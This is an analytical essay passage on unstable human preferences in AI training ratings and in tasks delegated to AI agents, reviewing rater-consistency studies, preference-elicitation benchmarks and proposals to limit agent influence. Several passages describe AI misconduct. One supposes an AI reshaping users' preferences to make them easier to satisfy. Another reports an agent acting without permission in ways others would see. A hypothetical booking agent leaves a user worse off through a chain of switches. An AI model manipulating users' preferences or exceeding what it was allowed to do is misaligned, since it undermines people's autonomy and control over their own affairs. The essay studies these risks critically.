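Unstable ratings matter most if they change what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They compared how much each person's scores varied across all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much that person's scores varied across randomly chosen requests. Suppose one person scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another gives all five a 90. The first will tend to look less consistent, but she may have noticed that some of the requests were harmless and others dangerous. Dropping people like her could remove some of the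 most careful raters and make the remaining group look stricter, because people who give nearly everything a high score have little room to vary. Comparing each person with her own overall variation reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Small groups of raters also disagree by chance. In simulations that drew five raters for each prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Drawing five raters from a random half would probably change some verdicts too, so a fair test would include that comparison. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but not that the remaining verdicts are closer to what people really think.

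Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that the raters were just not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and content of the prompts, and persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that developers could handle unstable ratings with better statistical models of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but think they would treat someone with no preference like someone whose preference depends on the wording. Only the second person's rating may contain anything useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a person chooses one answer over another 75% of the time, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

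Random errors like those on the app requests cancel out over many ratings, so some developers might argue that their methods already work well enough. But a shift like the one on the reactor requests does not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how common such shifts are, and whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They also concede that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably rest on stable preferences. Human ratings may become less important as developers train models on tasks that a computer can check, but Ghafouri and colleagues expect them to remain central to safety training and personalization.

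One proposal is for developers to have people rate about 5% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, this would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. The repeated items would be enough to identify people who answer almost at random, but developers would also need pairs of equivalent prompts to find out whether wording influences the ratings. Developers could not easily screen raters in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

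### Asking for a different kind of judgement

Repeating a question won't reveal that two people understand it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently. A developer who sees them disagree may mistake this difference in interpretation for a difference in what they want.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far an interface can change which question people answer. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then watched pairs of short clips and said which path they preferred.

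Suppose the vehicle makes three moves towards the goal in one clip and scores −3. In the other clip, it makes three moves away from the goal but collects two coins, and scores −1. The second clip has the higher score so far, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the first does. If the vehicle then goes straight to the goal and collects no more coins, it will finish four points behind where it would have finished after the first clip. A person who cares only about points might choose either clip, depending on whether she is judging the score so far or the quality of the driving.

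Some participants saw the score for each clip, others saw how far the play in each clip fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to judge by one of the measures also moved their choices towards it when they stayed with the same game. When they moved to a new game, only the training to judge by points still had an effect, perhaps because the other method was tiring to learn and apply. Changing only the wording of the question affected choices in some settings but not others.

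All the groups in a given game had learned the same rules and point values, so they probably didn't differ because they wanted different results. Like Achen's vague policy questions, "Which path do you prefer?" didn't specify what to judge, so people had to decide that themselves, and the interface influenced their decision. They were choosing paths for a vehicle on a grid, and ratings of chatbot answers may be harder or easier to influence. But the researchers could check people's choices against the game's known scoring system. A developer who asks raters which of two replies to a grieving user is better has no such system, and may not know whether the raters are judging accuracy, kindness or length.

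## Instructing AI agents in unfamiliar tasks

Giving a job to an AI agent differs from rating a chatbot's answer, which takes one judgement about something the user can already see. The agent's result doesn't exist yet, and the agent may make dozens of choices on the user's behalf before she sees it. Suppose a nurse in Leeds has accepted a post in Toronto and asks an agent to organise the move. She knows her start date and her rough budget. She has probably never asked herself whether she would rather sell her sofa or wait ten weeks for it to arrive in a shared container, or how much extra rent she would pay to live twenty minutes closer to her new hospital.

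### Asking about an intention that may not exist

AI safety researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it fails. An agent that books the nurse a window seat when she prefers the aisle has made a mistake, but it may still be intent-aligned.

A related proposal is to build AI that follows instructions as the user meant them. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd argues that this is harder than it first seemed, but probably still easier than giving an AI human values. One advantage is that the AI could catch misunderstandings early by predicting the likely results of a major request and checking with the user before acting. Nobody would have to write down a complete account of what is good, because the user could say what she wants now and the AI could ask when unsure.

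Intentions therefore seem easier to ask about than values, but asking can reveal an intention only if the user already has one. If the nurse wants to sell the sofa and forgot to say so, the agent can find out by asking. If she has no preference, the agent has none to follow until it asks, and the question may lead her to form one. Her preference could then depend on whether the agent mentions the ten-week wait or the price of a new sofa.

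In an unfamiliar task, a user's values may be easier to ask about than her intentions. The nurse could say at once that she cares about staying close to her parents and living somewhere quiet. Broad values are probably steadier than opinions on particular questions, so she might give the agent a more reliable answer about what matters to her than about which flat she wants. The agent would still have to infer from those values which flat would suit her.

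*intent alignment seems incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader objection that people don't have a single coherent intent for an AI to follow. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and so are people's answers when an AI asks them to clarify. At some point the AI has to stop asking and use its own judgement. Even a request to summarise a document without leaving out anything important involves a trade-off. The post concludes that the AI would have to work out what people would want on reflection, which is close to the problem that following instructions was supposed to avoid.

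Herd replied that the proposal concerns short-term intentions, and that an AI could follow a person's intent only where it exists. That restriction is sensible, but the AI would then have to recognise when a user has no intention and would need another rule for those cases.

### What sweater shoppers could answer

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that developers usually design agents for an expert who can answer any question about what she wants. They adapt a 1970s distinction from economics to describe three kinds of product feature. A shopper can state her preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples before she has a preference about an "experience" feature, such as a sweater's neckline. For a "credence" feature, she needs an explanation. Few people, for example, could choose between viscose and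 lyocell without learning how the fabrics differ. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people, depending on what they know.

To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Everyone got questions about the same ten features. They could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. People who asked for help received it and then saw the question again.

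All 25 participants asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations over the ten questions. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Only seven called themselves very familiar with sweaters, but sweaters are a common purchase. People can apparently use a type of product regularly and still have no answer ready about some of its features.

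The study doesn't show that most of the participants' preferences were missing, since asking for help with one question out of ten was enough to count. The form also offered help with every question, which may have encouraged people to take it. The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, and most participants were probably under 30.

A more basic difficulty is what Saracay and colleagues counted as a preference. They treated "I don't care" as a settled answer, which is right for someone who finds all necklines equally good, but someone who has never thought about necklines might say the same. They also accepted whatever people wrote after getting help, and didn't ask again later. Someone who looks at four necklines and picks one may have recognised a lasting taste or just picked the best of the four. The researchers could have shown different examples to two similar groups and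 checked whether both arrived at the same preferences, much as Tufano compared markets.

### A benchmark with a hidden target

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to users played by a language model. Each of the 300 simulated users is based on a real person's purchases or ratings, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, relying only on the preferences it has formed by that point. Both succeed if the user picks the target.

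Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when users' preferences developed during the conversation. Unformed preferences explain only part of this drop, because in the second case the agent also had to learn the preferences through conversation. The comparison is cleaner for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 57.0% when users started with incomplete requests but could answer any question, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

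The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained a technical feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said. Agents also described their examples incompletely. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with full ones from the catalogue, the success rate of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, rose from 36% to 46%. So some of the failures occurred because agents told users too little about the examples, a problem developers could fix.

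Unlike real users, each simulated user has a fixed target item, and her preference on every feature is whatever that item has. If the target sweater has a round neck, she will prefer round necks once she learns about necklines, whichever pictures the agent shows her. Saracay and colleagues describe users as constructing their preferences, but their simulated users discover preferences that are already set. An agent can fail to bring out a preference, but it can't lead the user to a different one. Once she has a preference, she never changes her mind. The researchers acknowledge that real people may be less stable, and that the simulated users are therefore easier to help.

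In another respect the simulated users may be harder to help than real people. The researchers used patterns in past purchases to decide which questions the simulated users could answer. If a person had chosen a feature much more often than its frequency in the catalogue would predict, her simulated counterpart could state a preference about it when asked. If she had chosen it about as often as expected, the counterpart needed examples, and if the feature was rare, an explanation. All the simulated clothes shoppers needed examples before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof, and all the simulated readers needed an explanation before they could name a preferred author. Most real people can answer both questions, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often a plain question fails.

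Newer models have also replaced the ones Saracay and colleagues tested, so the scores don't show how well current agents do. The gap between the two kinds of user may have narrowed if newer agents explain more.

### Preferences that appear during the task

Some preferences come up only because of what an agent finds. A traveller may not think about checked luggage until she sees a fare that includes it. *ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark for such cases, with 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, again using simulated users. It calls these preferences "triggered" and compares them with three other kinds. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models overall, satisfied each kind on a scale from 0 to 1.

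| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held but not mentioned | The user's shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A feature she would like but can do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy, with a fallback | A colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Checked luggage, once she sees it on offer | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in only about 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. Telling it to consider before each step whether it was unsure what the user wanted made little difference.

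The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both the shopping and travel scenarios. The shopping results support this, but in travel, three of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better on triggered preferences than on impossible ones. The shopping scores are also based on only about 35 triggered preferences, compared with about 175 for travel.

Some of these preferences may have been formed before the conversation. In one travel scenario, the user refuses to fly with any of three airlines but says so only if the agent brings the subject up. A real traveller with such a rule would almost certainly have had it before she spoke to the agent and left it out of her request, as Bond and colleagues' students left objectives off their lists. In a shopping scenario, the user wants exactly 19 servings of protein powder, but only once the agent mentions that size.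 It is hard to imagine anyone forming that preference. The preference for a fare with luggage is more realistic, though the traveller may just be remembering how much she has to carry.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train language models to help users find out what they want. It describes a user's wishes as a tree that runs from general to specific. Someone asking for a poem might know that she wants an animal in it, but not yet that she wants a pet, or that the pet should be a cat. She can ask only for what she already knows she wants. If an assistant asks what kind of animal she wants, she may have no answer, but a draft about a dog could make her realise that she wants a pet. During training, a model received a point each time it helped a simulated user discover another wish, minus a penalty for long replies. Real people also took part in a study.

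Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without the training and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to help people explore. If each group had 25 people, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model's advantage could easily be due to chance. One participant wrote that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", but they could have written this whether the assistant had uncovered a wish or suggested it.

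Kim and colleagues found only four conversations in which someone clearly reversed a preference. This fits their assumption that people add detail to what they want and rarely take it back. But participants spent only about 15 minutes on the whole task, and people can stick to an arbitrary starting point for that long, as the students who priced unpleasant noises did. The researchers say they model the discovery of preferences, so their assistant can bring up only things the user is already disposed to like. These dispositions are close to Simonson's inherent preferences. The researchers add that some users may start with no direction, which would give an assistant more influence over what those users end up wanting.

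### Limits on an agent's influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) make that influence their main concern in *Constructive Alignment*, which is an argument and reports no new experiment. They treat a person's preferences as one of the things that AI changes, whereas researchers usually treat them as a fixed target for AI to satisfy. In their model, what the AI does and how it presents the options can alter the outside world, what the person believes and what she prefers. An AI that only tried to maximise her satisfaction might therefore change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

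One proposal is that AI should improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. It should not set a person's short-term wants against her lasting values, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or move her preferences too far or too fast. She should still approve of what happened when she looks back. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To measure how far an AI has moved someone's preferences, Kanwal and Tran compare her with a baseline:

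influence = distance between (average preferences with the AI) and (average preferences under the baseline)

Suppose people like the nurse give a short commute a weight of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, after talking to a human relocation adviser, and 0.6 after using the agent. The agent's influence is then 0.2. A developer could estimate this difference by randomly assigning similar people to the adviser or the agent.

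The choice of baseline matters most when a preference is unformed. The nurse has no existing view of Toronto's neighbourhoods for the agent to preserve, and without an agent she would form one from websites or colleagues. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible one for educational software.

Comparing averages can also hide a great deal of influence. If the agent moved half of its users to a weight of 0.2 and the other half to 0.6, the average would still be 0.4 and the measured influence would be zero, even though each person's choice of neighbourhood could have depended on what the agent showed her first. To detect this, a developer would also have to look at the spread of preferences and at whether differences in what people saw predicted what they came to want.

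A user's later approval is not much protection either. The nurse would judge the move by the preferences she has afterwards, which the agent helped to form. If it steered her to a suburb and she came to like suburban life, she might sincerely approve. It is unclear whether wants that form at an AI's prompting carry the same authority as ones the user already had. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of each limit, but suggest that stricter requirements should apply to systems that influence people more. An agent that reorders someone's milk would then need far less scrutiny than one that advises them where to live.

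### What people hand over

How much this matters depends on what people delegate, and the evidence on that is limited. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey about which everyday and work activities people would hand to an agent. Most respondents knew a lot about AI, and they were judging hypothetical scenarios. The researchers warn that people might answer differently after experiencing real errors or benefits. For someone who has never used an agent, whether to let one handle her correspondence is itself an unfamiliar question, so some respondents may have formed their preferences while answering.

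Another survey, in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), asks people which of twelve purposes they use agents for, including debugging code, handling email, analysing data and planning trips. Such categories can't show how many tasks are unfamiliar, because familiarity depends on the user. Planning a trip may be routine for a sales manager but new to a student who has never flown. There seems to be no published count of how many delegated tasks are new to the person delegating them.

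In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five common daily tasks. They knew about AI, but most had little experience of delegating to an agent. They were often willing to tolerate imperfect results, but much less willing to accept the agent acting without permission when other people would see the action or nobody could undo it. People may therefore have firmer views about what an agent should be allowed to do without asking than about how the work should turn out. The sample is small, though, and some students may have formed these views only when the agent overstepped.

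### Groceries and a first move abroad

Better data are lacking, but Fischhoff's conditions are a rough guide to where preferences are likely to be unformed. The table applies them to the nurse's move and to a weekly grocery order for someone who has shopped for herself for years.

| Condition that favours a ready answer | Weekly grocery order | First international move |
|---|---|---|
| Personal familiarity | Met: she has made most of these choices many times | Not met: she has never moved abroad |
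| Personal consequences | Partly met: she eats the food, but a mistake costs little | Met: the move affects her work, savings and relationships |
| Public discussion | Partly met: people discuss prices and diets, but not which yoghurt she should buy | Partly met: people discuss rents and emigration, but not her own trade-offs |
| Few outcomes | Mostly met: each item differs in price, taste and little else | Not met: one choice can affect tax, travel, friendships and career |
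| Outcomes that are easy to compare | Mostly met: shops list prices and sizes | Not met: she has no common measure for rent and distance from her parents |
| Outcomes she has already experienced | Met for her usual items | Mostly not met: she has lived in flats, but not in Toronto |

The conditions suggest that most of the shopper's preferences are settled and many of the nurse's are unformed. The move fully meets only the condition of personal consequences, and high stakes alone seem to be a weak substitute for practice. This is only a prediction, because nobody seems to have tested the conditions on people instructing agents.

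Both tasks also have exceptions. The nurse may be certain that her cat is coming with her and that she can't sleep beside a main road. The grocery shopper may have no idea what she wants if her usual oat milk is out of stock, or if she is cooking an Ethiopian dinner for the first time. So it makes more sense to ask whether each choice is familiar than whether the whole task is.

Saracay and colleagues' scheme could help an agent decide how to raise each choice. The agent can ask for the date when the nurse must leave her flat. It would do better to show her a few neighbourhoods than to ask what kind she likes. Before asking about insurance, it should explain that one policy would pay for a new sofa, while a cheaper one would pay only what her old sofa was worth. These methods may produce an answer in every case, but she might give a different one next week.

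### When a missing preference does little harm

Much of what people delegate is probably routine, and for routine work an agent can often rely on the user's past choices, so it shouldn't treat every instruction as a problem. But a routine task may still contain unsettled choices. If a weekly grocery order involves 30 choices and the shopper has settled preferences on 95% of them, the agent will still face one or two each week where she has no settled preference. An agent that keeps repeating past orders could also make her habits look more settled than they are. Players in Delaney and colleagues' study often stopped exploring while there were better fruits they hadn't tried. A shopper whose agent reorders the same basket may not even see the alternatives. For groceries the loss is small, and she can correct it whenever she likes.

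A user may also be able to judge a draft she couldn't have described in advance. The sweater shoppers usually had an answer once they saw examples, and writers routinely find out what they want to say by reacting to what they have written. For a letter or a travel plan, showing a draft may well work better than asking a long list of questions.

Showing the user a draft works less well when they don't know what to look for. In the clothing part of Saracay and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations in 65% of cases, but the simulated users picked it in only 56% of cases, partly because they had not learned about the features that set it apart. A draft can also fix the user's attention on one possibility. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from an AI's polished, finished output, and students in Bond and colleagues'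 research overlooked more objectives after seeing a few samples. Two or three contrasting drafts might reduce this effect, though the user would still see only the possibilities the agent included.

An agent can't draft every result. The nurse can read about a neighbourhood and look at photographs, but she can't preview a year of living there. The agent could book a short let for her first month, which would give her some experience of living there before she signs a lease. That would also follow Kanwal and Tran's advice to keep options open while preferences are uncertain.

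An agent can also use a person's basic values to fill the gaps. An agent that knows the nurse cares about money, quiet and seeing her parents may not need to ask her about each removal company. If one company is cheaper, faster and more reliable than the rest, it is the best choice however she weighs those qualities.

Values give less guidance when the options involve a real trade-off. Ana and Ruth shared the same values and still voted differently on the river cleanup. The agent can't tell from the nurse's values how much extra rent a quieter street is worth to her, and it may not be able to work this out from her past either. When Saracay and colleagues gave two models access to users' earlier purchases or ratings, the models' success rates were lower in all six comparisons, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance. A record of purchases is not the same as a statement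 of values, and newer models may use such records better. But the result doesn't support the idea that an agent with a user's history can skip the conversation.

Gaps are easiest to dismiss when any option will do. Few people would care which of two identical removal vans turns up. Benchmarks can make such gaps look more serious than they are. Saracay and colleagues count a sweater as a failure if it isn't the target, even though their catalogue contains more than 37,000 items and the real shopper might have been just as happy with several others. The students who used OpenClaw tolerated imperfect results, which also suggests that people often don't need the best possible outcome.

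However, a user who can't rank two options may still be harmed if an agent assumes that either will do. Suppose the woman who couldn't rank flats A and B, either before or after A was improved, leaves the booking to an agent that treats every such pair as equally good. It reserves the improved flat A, switches to B when a booking fee makes that convenient, then switches to another flat that is just like A before the improvements. She had no objection to either switch, but she ends up with a flat that is plainly worse than the first one.

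The agent could avoid this by remembering what it had already secured for her and refusing anything worse. It could also test for indifference with a small improvement, such as £10 off the monthly rent of one flat. If that decides the matter, the agent can probably choose for her next time. If even £50 makes no difference, she hasn't worked out the trade-off. When the choice is also hard to reverse, as with a year's lease, the agent has good reason to show her the trade-off before signing.
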